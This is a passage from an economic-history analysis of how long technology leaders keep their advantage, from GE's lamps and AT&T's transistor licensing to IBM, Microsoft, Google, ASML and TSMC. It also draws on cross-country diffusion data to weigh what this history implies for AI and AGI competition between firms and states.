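| 1896 | about 50% | GE had enforced the patent, which then expired |
| 1912 | about 80% | GE had absorbed National Lamp |
| 1914 | about 64% | Small firms were infringing GE's newer patents |
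| 1928 | about 63% | GE's licences held rivals to quotas |
| 1941 | about 57% | GE's most important patents had expired |

The jump to 80% resulted from an antitrust case. GE owned most of the shares in National Lamp, a group of smaller manufacturers that had combined to compete with it. The government considered National a sham competitor, and the 1911 decree that settled the case required GE to take it over completely. Rogers thinks National could have survived as a real rival, and that the decree probably reduced competition.

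By then GE had a better lamp. It had bought an Austrian patent on tungsten filaments, and William Coolidge, a researcher in its laboratory, had found a way to draw tungsten into durable wire. The new lamp gave about 10 lumens per watt, compared with 1.7 for Edison's lamp of 1881. GE licensed the technology to Westinghouse and several small firms, but limited each licensee's sales to a fixed percentage of GE's.

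Between 1935 and 1939 GE made profits of $16 million to $21 million a year on lamp sales of about $45 million, a return of 20% to 30% on the capital invested. Its market share shrank by an average of only 1.3% a year between 1912 and 1941. Reich (1992), in *Lighting the Path to Profit*, attributes GE's half-century of control over the lamp market to its own research, its purchases of other people's patents, favourable deals with suppliers, and cartels at home and abroad.

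GE kept its lead for a long time, but its profit from all its products in the late 1930s never exceeded $63 million a year, less than 0.1% of American national income. The gain from electricity must have been many times larger, so GE captured only a small share of it.

The lead weakened when the technology changed. GE and Westinghouse developed the fluorescent lamp in the 1930s but introduced it slowly, because they wanted to protect their sales of ordinary lamps and because the electric utilities, which bought GE's heavy equipment, feared that efficient lamps would reduce demand for power. Sylvania, a licensee with about 5.5% of the ordinary lamp market, had much less to lose. It marketed fluorescent lamps aggressively and soon had 20% of the fluorescent market.

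In 1949 a court ordered GE to license its existing lamp patents free of charge but refused to split up the lamp business. The four largest manufacturers still had 87% of the market in 1972, down from 93% in 1954. Rogers attributes this concentration to economies of scale and to households' preference for GE bulbs, which cost more than other brands in the shops surveyed. GE sold its consumer lighting business in 2020, after light-emitting diodes had displaced the filament lamp.

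### Power stations and factories

Companies that sold electricity were harder to displace than companies that sold equipment. Edison opened a power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882, and local companies soon built others across the country. Once a company had wired a district, a competitor would have to run a second, expensive set of wires down the same streets.

Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to regulate electric utilities in 1907, and most other states followed. The commissions generally protected a utility from competition in its area and set prices that covered its costs plus a permitted return on capital. Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary and the head of Chicago's electric company, had argued for such regulation since 1898 because he preferred it to competition or city ownership. Regulation preserved the utilities' monopolies, and many kept their territories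 for a century, but it also limited their rents.

The largest economic gains from electricity came late, in factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920.

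In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. The machines that needed the most power had to be close to the engine, which often meant a cramped building of several storeys. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Productivity barely improved, according to History News Network.

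The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of production, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and many old ones still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. Workers also needed more training and different contracts, because they now made more decisions. David linked about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

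Edison's lamp patent had expired a quarter of a century earlier. No equipment maker could have collected most of the gain from factory electrification anyway, because its customers did much of the necessary investment and reorganisation within their own businesses.

### ENIAC and IBM's mainframes

John Mauchly and Presper Eckert completed ENIAC, usually considered the first general-purpose electronic computer, at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. They started a company to sell computers, ran short of money, and sold it in 1950 to Remington Rand, a maker of office equipment. Their UNIVAC computer went to the US Census Bureau in 1951.

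Eckert and Mauchly applied for a patent on ENIAC in 1947, but the patent office did not grant it until 1964. Remington Rand, by then part of Sperry Rand, sought royalties from other computer makers, and one of them, Honeywell, challenged the patent. In October 1973 a federal judge struck it down, ruling that the machine had been in public use for too long before the application and that its inventors had taken basic ideas from an earlier computer by the physicist John Atanasoff.

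The ruling meant that nobody owned the basic idea of the electronic computer, but by about 1956 the inventors had already lost their lead in the market to IBM. IBM had been selling most of the punched-card machines that large offices used for their accounts, so it had the customers, sales staff and service engineers that a computer business needed (complementary assets, in Teece's sense). Its first electronic computers arrived a little later than UNIVAC but sold better.

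IBM had about 70% of the mainframe market through most of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1964 it announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A customer could move to a larger IBM machine without rewriting its software, but usually had to rewrite it to switch to a competitor's. From 1975 Gene Amdahl, one of the designers of System/360, sold machines that ran IBM's programs, and Japanese manufacturers did the same. They took some of IBM's sales but did not displace it.

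A 1956 decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent. The Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation in 1969 but dropped the case in 1982. Early in the case, IBM began to charge separately for software, which helped independent software companies to grow. How far the lawsuit caused that decision is disputed.

Smaller computers eventually hurt IBM because they could do more and more of the work done on mainframes. The company lost $8.1 billion in 1993. It still dominated mainframes, but they had become a much smaller part of computing. IBM's lead in the industry as a whole had lasted about 35 years. Its current mainframes can still run programs written for System/360.

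### The transistor and the 1956 consent decree

IBM's later machines and almost all other modern electronics depend on the transistor, which three physicists invented in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Few first movers have been in a better position to profit from an invention. AT&T controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls, and its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment.

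AT&T licensed the transistor to almost anyone who asked. The government had sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and the company's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that a licence cost $25,000, which counted towards future royalties, and that the royalty rate fell from 5% of the selling price in 1950 to 2% in 1953. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how to make transistors.

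One small licensee, the company that became Sony, was struggling to stay in business when it took the licence, according to *Fostering the diffusion of general purpose technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). In 1957 it released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on one of Bell's courses. AT&T also stood to gain, because its telephone system was going to need a great many transistors and its engineers hoped that outsiders would make them cheaper and more reliable.

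The antitrust case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to everyone except three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. It also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications, so the company could not compete in the computer industry that its invention had made possible. AT&T kept Western Electric after the Defense Department lobbied on AT&T's behalf.

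Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether the patents had been holding back other companies. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, since a citation indicates that the new invention builds on the earlier one. They compared these counts with those for other patents in the same technical field that appeared in the same year and had received as many citations before the lawsuit.

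Citations to the two groups of patents followed similar trends until the decree. Over the next five years, citations to Bell's patents were 17% higher than expected from the comparison group. The increase was about 32% among individual inventors and young, small companies, but only about 6% among large, older ones. This fits the view that AT&T's patents had mainly blocked small firms, which had few patents of their own to offer in exchange.

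None of the increase occurred in telecommunications. Other manufacturers could now copy AT&T's telephone equipment for free, but AT&T owned the local telephone companies, which kept buying from Western Electric. They also refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study. AT&T's lead in telephone equipment evidently rested on its control of the customers. The lead survived the loss of its patents and lasted until the government brought another case in 1974, which led to the company's break-up in 1984.

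For the transistor itself, the licences of 1952 seem to have mattered more than the decree. From 1953, citations to Bell's transistor patents rose by about 52% compared with similar patents, and Nagler and colleagues found no further rise when the licences became free in 1956. Access to a licence on standard terms apparently mattered more than its price. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the 52% at face value, because it is hard to find a fair comparison for an invention as exceptional as the transistor. Citations also measure follow-on invention rather than profit, so neither study shows how much rent AT&T gave up.

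### The IBM PC

IBM was late to personal computers, which other companies had been selling since the mid-1970s. To catch up quickly, it built its first PC, released in August 1981, largely from other companies' parts. Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft supplied the operating system, which it had bought from a small Seattle firm for less than $100,000. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers.

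IBM's PC quickly became the standard for business computing. But IBM owned only one important part of it, a small program that connected the hardware to the operating system. Compaq wrote its own version without copying IBM's code and began selling a compatible computer in 1983. Other firms followed, and competition drove down prices. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new proprietary design, but most of the industry kept using the old one. Compaq was selling more PCs than IBM by 1994, and IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

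Computers compatible with the IBM PC still needed Microsoft's operating system and an Intel processor or a copy of one. Software companies wrote for Microsoft's system because most people used it, and people bought it because it had the most software. In 1999 a judge found that Windows, Microsoft's later operating system, had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs for about a decade. An earlier system, CP/M, had led the market before the IBM PC, so Microsoft was not first here either.

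In 1998 the federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting this monopoly. A judge ordered the company's break-up in June 2000. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up order, and the case ended with limits on the company's conduct. Windows remains the leading system on PCs more than 40 years after the original deal with IBM. It never established itself on smartphones, but Microsoft found other sources of profit, especially renting out computing power, and earned more than $100 billion in the year to June 2025.

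Intel made the first microprocessor in 1971 and led the market for PC processors for decades, but it missed the shift to phones and then fell behind in manufacturing. It lost almost $19 billion in 2024. AMD made compatible processors for most of this period, partly because IBM had insisted on a second supplier, but for many years it had only a minority of sales. As with IBM's mainframes, direct imitation hurt Intel less than a change in the kind of computer people wanted.

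### The internet

The inventors of the internet did not try to own it. In the 1970s, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn designed its basic protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, with funding from the US Defense Department. Anyone could use the protocols without paying. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, and CERN gave up its rights to the Web software in April 1993.

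If CERN had tried to collect a rent from the web, it might have ended up with very little. In early 1993 the web had a popular competitor, the University of Minnesota's Gopher. When the university announced that it would charge some organisations for running Gopher servers, many developers turned to the web. With network effects this strong, even a modest early charge can send people to a free alternative.

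Because no one owned the protocols, companies competed over the products that used them. Netscape released its web browser in December 1994, and within about two years most people on the web were using it. The company went public in August 1995, and investors valued it at almost $3 billion on the first day. That same month, Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, which it gave away and soon included with Windows. Microsoft also pressed computer makers not to promote Netscape's browser. By the early 2000s, Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market.

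Netscape led the browser market for only about three years, but its founders and early investors still became rich. AOL agreed in November 1998 to buy the company for shares worth $4.2 billion. Microsoft's lead didn't last either. Mozilla's Firefox, which grew out of Netscape's code, gained users from 2004, and Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in about 2012. Switching browsers was easy because web pages followed open standards, although Microsoft had tried to tie some pages to its own software.

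Google entered search late. Yahoo, Lycos and AltaVista were all well known when Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998. It ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which gave noticeably better results. Its main source of income was an auction system, similar to one GoTo.com had pioneered, in which advertisers bid to appear next to search results. Google settled the resulting patent dispute in 2004 by giving shares to Yahoo, which had bought GoTo.com's successor.

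Google has led the search market for more than twenty years. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that it handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020, and that in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default on other companies' phones and browsers. Search engines also use data from each search to improve their results, and a small rival has far fewer searches to learn from. But the judge accepted that Google had the best search engine, and it is hard to tell how much of its share comes from quality. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, but refused to make it sell Chrome.

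Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.3% of American GDP. That is several times GE's share in the late 1930s, though about half of Alphabet's revenue comes from abroad. The most successful firms of the internet era therefore seem to have earned more relative to the economy than the leading electrical company did, and most of their profits came after Nordhaus's data end in 2001. Part of these profits is a normal return on capital, and people who search the internet for free receive benefits that do not appear in anyone's accounts.

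### ASML and TSMC

ASML, a Dutch firm that most computer users never deal with, holds one of the strongest positions in computing today. It makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength lets them print the smallest features. Chipmakers began using these machines for large-scale production in 2019, and the most advanced chips now depend on them.

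ASML entered the market late. Philips and another Dutch company founded it in 1984, when American and Japanese firms led, and it passed the Japanese leader, Nikon, only in the early 2000s. Much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet light took place in Japan and in American government laboratories. ASML spent about two decades turning that research into a working product, with money from customers including Intel and mirrors that only the German company Zeiss could make. Patents are only a small part of what protects ASML, because a competitor would also have to recreate the machine and its network of specialised suppliers.

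TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in Taiwan in 1987, was the first company to make only chips designed by others. By late 2024 it had about two-thirds of the world market for contract chipmaking and made the great majority of the most advanced chips. Each new generation of factories costs tens of billions of dollars, which TSMC pays for with orders from many customers. Because it doesn't sell chips of its own design, those customers don't have to worry about giving their designs to a competitor.

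Nvidia designs many of the chips used for AI, and TSMC makes them for it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at the beginning of 2024. The supply chain therefore has at least three firms in a row that their customers would struggle to replace.

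ASML has fewer competitors than TSMC or Nvidia but earns less. It made a profit of about €7.6 billion in 2024, while TSMC made about $36 billion that year and Nvidia made $73 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. ASML sells its most advanced machines to only a few large chipmakers, which can bargain hard and delay orders. It would also harm itself if it set prices so high that they built fewer factories. The owner of a scarce input earns a lasting rent, but the size of that rent depends on who the buyers are and what they can do without the input.

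### What the lasting leaders controlled

Most of the durable leads rested on a standard, a network or a scarce input, whether or not the leader had been first.

| Business | First mover | Who earned the lasting profits | How long the lead held | What preserved or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric lamps | Edison's companies | GE, their successor | 1890s to at least the 1970s | Patents, cartels and brand preserved it; new kinds of lamp weakened it |
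| Mainframe computers | Eckert and Mauchly | IBM | About 1956 to the early 1990s | Customers' software preserved it; small computers ended its importance |
| Transistors | AT&T | Various licensees | AT&T gave it up from 1952 | Antitrust pressure led to open licensing |
| PC hardware | Several firms before IBM | No firm for long | IBM led for about a decade | Compatible machines ended it |
| PC operating systems | CP/M's maker, among others | Microsoft | Early 1980s to the present | The stock of Windows software preserved it |
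| Web browsers | Berners-Lee, then Netscape | No firm for long | Netscape led for about three years | Microsoft's free browser ended it |
| Web search | Several firms in 1993–95 | Google | Early 2000s to the present | Quality, data and default contracts preserve it |
| Lithography | American firms | ASML | Early 2000s to the present | Machines and suppliers that rivals cannot match preserve it |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | TSMC | 1987 to the present | Scale and customers' trust preserve it |

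The study of AT&T's decree provides the best evidence for this reading because it compares markets that differed in whether AT&T controlled access to customers. AT&T lost its patent protection in every market on the same day. Other firms built on its inventions where they could reach customers, but not in the market where AT&T controlled the buyers.

Lock-in explains some cases less well. GE kept its lead in lamps mostly through patents, research and its reputation, although anyone's bulb could fit a standard socket. Internet Explorer had over 90% of the browser market and came free with the dominant operating system, yet it lost to better browsers in about a decade. Google has kept its lead in search even though users can switch to another engine in seconds.

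This reading also risks explaining everything in hindsight. In 1982 most observers would have said that IBM controlled the PC standard, since the machine carried its name and competitors advertised theirs as IBM-compatible. It became clear only several years later that Microsoft and Intel held the parts that mattered. To predict who will profit from a new technology, anyone using this reading must identify in advance which part will be scarce, and IBM got that wrong despite having more information than anyone else.

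### How often governments ended a lead

Governments acted against most of these leaders but seldom removed them. The clearest exceptions both involve AT&T, which gave up control of the transistor under threat of a lawsuit and lost its telephone monopoly after a later one. State commissions limited electric utilities' profits and left their monopolies in place. GE, IBM, Microsoft and Google all faced major antitrust cases but were not broken up, and one of GE's cases doubled its market share.

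Imitation ended Edison's early lead in lamps and IBM's in PCs. Elsewhere the greater threat was a substitute, such as the small computers that took work from mainframes or the phones that drew people away from PCs. In each case of substitution, the old leader was still strong in its original market when that market became less important.

Court cases may have had larger indirect effects. Some people argue that Google could grow because Microsoft, after its own trial, did not dare to use Windows against it. That is plausible, but Microsoft was also slow to see how profitable search advertising would be, and it is impossible to know what would have happened without the trial. AT&T's transistor licences are better evidence that fear of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour, because AT&T changed its policy years before any judgment.

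All of these courts and commissions had authority over the firms they restrained. No comparable body can order a country that leads in a technology to share its patents or break up its industry, though its rivals can copy the technology or find a substitute.

These cases cannot show how common durable leads are. Historians and regulators pay most attention to companies that became dominant, so a list of well-known examples will contain too many of them. The cases are also not independent, because IBM's choices in 1981 largely created Microsoft's position and strengthened Intel's, and most of the firms operated under the same American laws. The leads of Google, ASML and TSMC have not ended, so their eventual length is unknown. A similar list drawn up in 1985 would have shown IBM with an unbroken lead of almost thirty years.

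## Cross-country data on how technologies spread

Firms' profits are only part of what a country gains from a technology. Much of the gain depends on how early the country adopts the technology and how intensively it uses it. Economists have estimated both for more than a hundred countries, covering the past two centuries.

### Measuring arrival and use

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Intensity of use is how much of the technology a country uses after it arrives, relative to the size of the country's economy. Use could be measured in kilowatt-hours generated for electricity and in number of machines for computers.

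Records of first use are patchy, and a single imported machine would not mean much anyway. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn therefore infer the adoption date from the way use grows. Leaving out some adjustments for income per person and general trends, their equation is:

**ln(use / national income) = b + c·t + k·ln(t − v − D)**

Here t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constants c and k describe the technology and are the same everywhere, while b differs by country and measures intensity of use. The last term rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens. If a country's curve is still steep, the technology probably arrived recently, whereas a curve that has flattened at a low level means the country has had the technology for some time but uses little of it.

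For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan had a few steamships in the 1850s, so these dates are closer to the start of serious use than to the first ship.

The method often fails. In Comin and Hobijn (2008), an early draft of their main paper, it gave plausible and precise estimates for only 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. Most of the rest implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Failures were common for old technologies in poor countries, where lags tend to be longest, so the averages may make diffusion look faster than it was.

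### Shorter lags, but not more equal use

The published version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Newer technologies spread faster. In the draft, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet or modern globalisation.

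*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extends this work to mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and reports that lags fell from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure seems too high, since the only technologies in the data invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of seven and two years.

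Their estimates for three general-purpose technologies are:

| | Electricity | Personal computers | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention date used | 1882 | 1973 | 1983 |
| Average adoption lag | 49 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| Range of lags, leaving out the fastest and slowest tenth of countries | 19 to 71 years | 11 to 17 years | 1 to 9 years |
| Average intensity of use, compared with advanced economies | 46% | 50% | 44% |

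The internet arrived about eight times faster than electricity, yet the average country uses both a little under half as intensively as the advanced economies do. The usage figures account for differences in national income, so the gap does not simply reflect poor countries buying less of everything.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged*, compared the spread of 25 technologies in 17 rich countries and the rest of the world. They call the rich countries Western, although the group includes Japan. They found that the two groups converged in how soon they adopted new technologies but diverged in how intensively they used them. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter outside the West and 0.8% shorter in the West. The gap in intensity of use was small for the spinning machinery of the 1770s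 and much larger for most twentieth-century technologies.

An older finding of convergence is compatible with this. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in around 17 years. This convergence happens after a technology appears, as late adopters start using it and catch up with early ones. Comin and Mestieri measure the gap that would remain even if every country had adopted at the same time, and that gap has grown from one technology to the next.

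A convergence rate of 4% a year is much slower than Nordhaus's decay rate of 20%. At a discount rate of 5%, an advantage that shrinks by 4% a year is worth 56% as much as a permanent one, compared with 20% at Nordhaus's rate. But the 4% rate measures convergence among all countries, and a leader's closest rival may catch up far sooner.

### How much of the income gap this explains

In 1820 average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of lags and intensity into a growth model to see how much of this widening they could reproduce. In the model, the income gap grew by a factor of 2.95, compared with 3.9 in the data.

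They then held each measure constant in turn. In the nineteenth century, differences in adoption lags accounted for about half of the widening in the income gap. In the twentieth century, lags converged and by themselves would have narrowed the gap. If intensity of use had not diverged, the model's income gap in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

This is an accounting exercise, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. A country may use little electricity because the government taxes it heavily, firms cannot borrow to buy machines, or the country lacks trained electricians. Comin and Mestieri also assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented since the Industrial Revolution.

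WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) argues that digital technology is now narrowing the gap in intensity, but the evidence is limited. In the working paper behind the report, the convergence appears only for the three technologies invented after 1990, which are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Poorer countries seem to use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced economies do, but the data count everyone within range of a network, even people without a phone. For mobile phones themselves, the average country's intensity is 43% of the advanced economies' level.

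### Ding's argument about great powers

Most of this research compares rich countries with poor ones, but a state deciding whether to compete in AI is more likely to worry about a rival at a similar level of development. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such rivalries in his doctoral thesis (Ding 2021) and later in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

Ding opposes the leading-sector view, which he calls the standard explanation. According to this view, a technological revolution creates a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. The country that dominates innovation in those industries collects monopoly profits while the industries are young, and those profits help make it the leading economy. Its lead should be greatest early on, before competitors learn to copy.

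Ding thinks that the important technologies are general-purpose ones, and that they raise productivity only after decades of adaptation in many ordinary industries. In his account, the country that spreads the technology most widely at home gains the most, even if others invented it or sell more of the equipment. This depends more on a large supply of people with ordinary engineering skills, and on schools and technical standards that spread good practice between firms, than on a few brilliant laboratories.

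In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that the book explains how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity but does not fully explain why Britain became a great power.

The adoption lags in Comin and Hobijn's draft provide a rough check. The table shows how many years before the average country each country or group adopted a technology. Negative numbers mean it adopted the technology later than average.

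| | United States | Britain | Japan | Other OECD members | East Asian "Tigers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 93 | 76 | 5 | 50 | −31 |
| Telephone | 52 | 34 | 36 | 28 | −25 |
| Electricity | 37 | 43 | 32 | 25 | −10 |
| Cars | 31 | 31 | 16 | 13 | −18 |
| Personal computers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Internet | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries, and the Tigers are Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

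The Tigers and nineteenth-century Japan fit the broad idea that a country can prosper by adopting what others invent. Japan was far behind in adopting steamships but had almost caught up by the time of electricity. Its income per person rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 126% in 1980. The Tigers caught up later, and their output per person grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995.

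### Britain, America and Japan

Britain's main rivals in the First Industrial Revolution were France and the Netherlands. France had excellent scientists and engineering schools and produced important inventions, including chlorine bleaching, which British textile firms soon adopted. Britain had many more mechanics, millwrights and instrument makers who could build and repair machines. Ding argues that Britain's advantage came from mechanising many industries rather than from cotton alone.

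The timing supports him. Cotton spinning grew very rapidly from the 1780s, but British output per person grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830. If profits from one leading industry had driven growth, it should have sped up sooner. However, Britain also invented the best spinning machines and steam engines and dominated the cotton trade. Since it led in invention, in the leading sector and in diffusion, we cannot tell from this case which of the three was decisive.

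The Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a better test of the explanations. By 1913 German firms made well over four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, the most science-based industry of the time, and Germany was also strong in electrical equipment. Yet the United States overtook Britain in output per person soon after 1900, while Germany remained about a quarter below Britain. Ding attributes America's success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. He thinks electricity came too late to explain why America overtook Britain, which fits Paul David's finding that electric motors did not supply half of American factory power until around 1920.

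Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags also suggest that the United States did not pull ahead by adopting technologies earlier. They estimate that Britain adopted electricity slightly before the United States and cars at the same time. If technology explains America's lead, the difference must be in how widely American firms used it.

The machine-tool story faces a serious objection. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry found that American factory workers were already almost twice as productive as British ones in 1870, and that this ratio had barely changed by 1910. America overtook Britain mainly because its services became more productive and its workers left farming. This fits better use of technology across the whole economy better than it fits an explanation centred on manufacturing. America also had a huge internal market and abundant land, coal and oil.

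Japan never overtook the United States economically, though the leading-sector view implied that it would and many people in the late 1980s expected it to. Japanese companies then made roughly three-quarters of the world's supply of the main type of computer memory chip and led in consumer electronics. But Japan's output per person, adjusted for prices, peaked at a little over 80% of the American level around 1990 and had fallen to about 70% by 2010.

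Ding argues that American firms outside the electronics industry made better use of computers, helped by a larger supply of software engineers. American productivity did accelerate in the mid-1990s, partly in retailing and wholesaling, which had invested heavily in information technology. But Japan also suffered a crash in share and land prices from 1990, followed by a banking crisis and an ageing population. By Comin and Hobijn's estimates, Japan adopted personal computers only three years after the United States, and mobile phones two years before. So here too, any American advantage must have come from more intensive use. Ding's argument depends on that difference, but adoption lags don't measure it.

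The leading-sector view fits the German and Japanese cases poorly, because dominating a celebrated industry did not bring either country economic leadership. Ding's explanation fits all three cases, but three cases can't rule out the alternatives. Hindsight may also bias the analysis, because a historian who knows which country won can search for a technology that the winner used more widely than others did.

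### Britain's share of world output

Britain is also the strongest counterexample to the idea that technological leaders gain little. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how the world's manufacturing output was divided:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
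| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 2% to 23% in 130 years, while it had about 2% of the world's people. The early figures are rough, but errors in them could hardly explain a twelvefold increase. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, uses this example to argue that one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

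Britain's lead did not depend on a lasting monopoly. Parliament banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but many people evaded these laws. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and was soon running a spinning mill in Rhode Island. William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Even so, Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average country in their data adopted mechanical spinning 130 years after its invention. Other countries could obtain the machines, but most lacked the mechanics, cheap coal, transport and customers that made them worth having.

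The lead was also temporary. Britain's share peaked around 1880, a century after the first successful spinning mules and rotary steam engines. The United States passed Britain in the 1890s, and Germany had done so by 1913. Between 1880 and 1913 Britain's share fell by an average of 1.6% a year, a slower decline than is usual for a firm that loses its lead.

Britain's share of total world output rose less than its share of world manufacturing. According to Angus Maddison, whose historical estimates most of these studies use, Britain's share of total output rose from 5.2% in 1820 to about 9% in 1870, and was still above 8% in 1913. About a third of the rise to 1870 came from Britain's population growing faster than the rest of the world's. In Bairoch's estimates, Britain's share of manufacturing rose partly because handicraft industries in India and China shrank, in many places because they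 could not compete with British cloth.

A country can produce a large share of output without capturing a large share of the gains. British mills competed fiercely, so the price of cotton goods fell along with the cost of making them. Over the first half of the nineteenth century, Britain had to export more and more goods to pay for a given quantity of imports, so foreign buyers received much of the benefit of its rising productivity. Britain gained higher wages, a larger tax base and the industry to equip a navy, but few of its manufacturers earned lasting rents. The British case therefore fits Nordhaus's low estimate of innovators' share of the gains. It also shows that a country can gain power and income that do not appear as excess profit for anyone.

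### Access without equal benefit

Comin and Hobijn's model gives a rough estimate of how much income a country loses by adopting technologies late. In the model, technical progress raises income by about 2% a year, so a country that adopts everything D years late has e^(−0.02D) times the income it would have without the lag. A five-year lag costs about 10% of income, and a 25-year lag costs 39%. The loss lasts as long as the lag, even if the country eventually gets every technology and nobody charges it a monopoly price. Across 123 countries, these lags explained about a quarter of the differences in income.

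Lags in rich countries have been much shorter than the worldwide averages. The researchers estimate that the United States was 43 years ahead of the typical OECD country in steam and motor ships, 12 years ahead in electricity, five in personal computers and one in the internet. A rich country that let others invent these technologies would have lost a good deal in the nineteenth century and much less in the late twentieth.

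Generative AI spread faster still. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. According to Fink and colleagues, the American share of its traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% within a month. The technology could spread this fast because it ran on computers, phones and networks that people already had.

Trying a chatbot, however, is very different from reorganising a hospital or a tax office around one. The newest infrastructure is still unevenly spread. In 2023, 12% of Africans had access to a 5G mobile network, compared with 74% of Europeans. The ability to build on other people's ideas is also uneven. WIPO used patents to track new combinations of existing technical knowledge. When such a combination originated in India, American inventors reused it after three years on average, while Indian inventors took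 11 years. The country where an idea starts can be slower to exploit it than a foreign country with more engineers and capital.

This history is a limited guide to AGI for two reasons. First, a lag of a given length leaves a country further behind when the leader is growing faster. If a technology raised the leader's income growth from 2% to 10% a year, a country five years behind would have an income 39% below the leader's instead of 10%, so lags would have to become much shorter just to keep the gap the same. Second, most of the technologies in these datasets came from companies that wanted to sell them abroad. The lags measure how slowly countries adopt technology they are largely free to buy, and a leader that refused to sell could make those lags longer.

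## The market for AI models since 2023

Since 2023, dozens of companies have released competing AI models, and researchers have run the same tests on many of them. The results show how long a developer can stay ahead of its competitors more directly than the spread of generative AI, which reached users almost everywhere within days.

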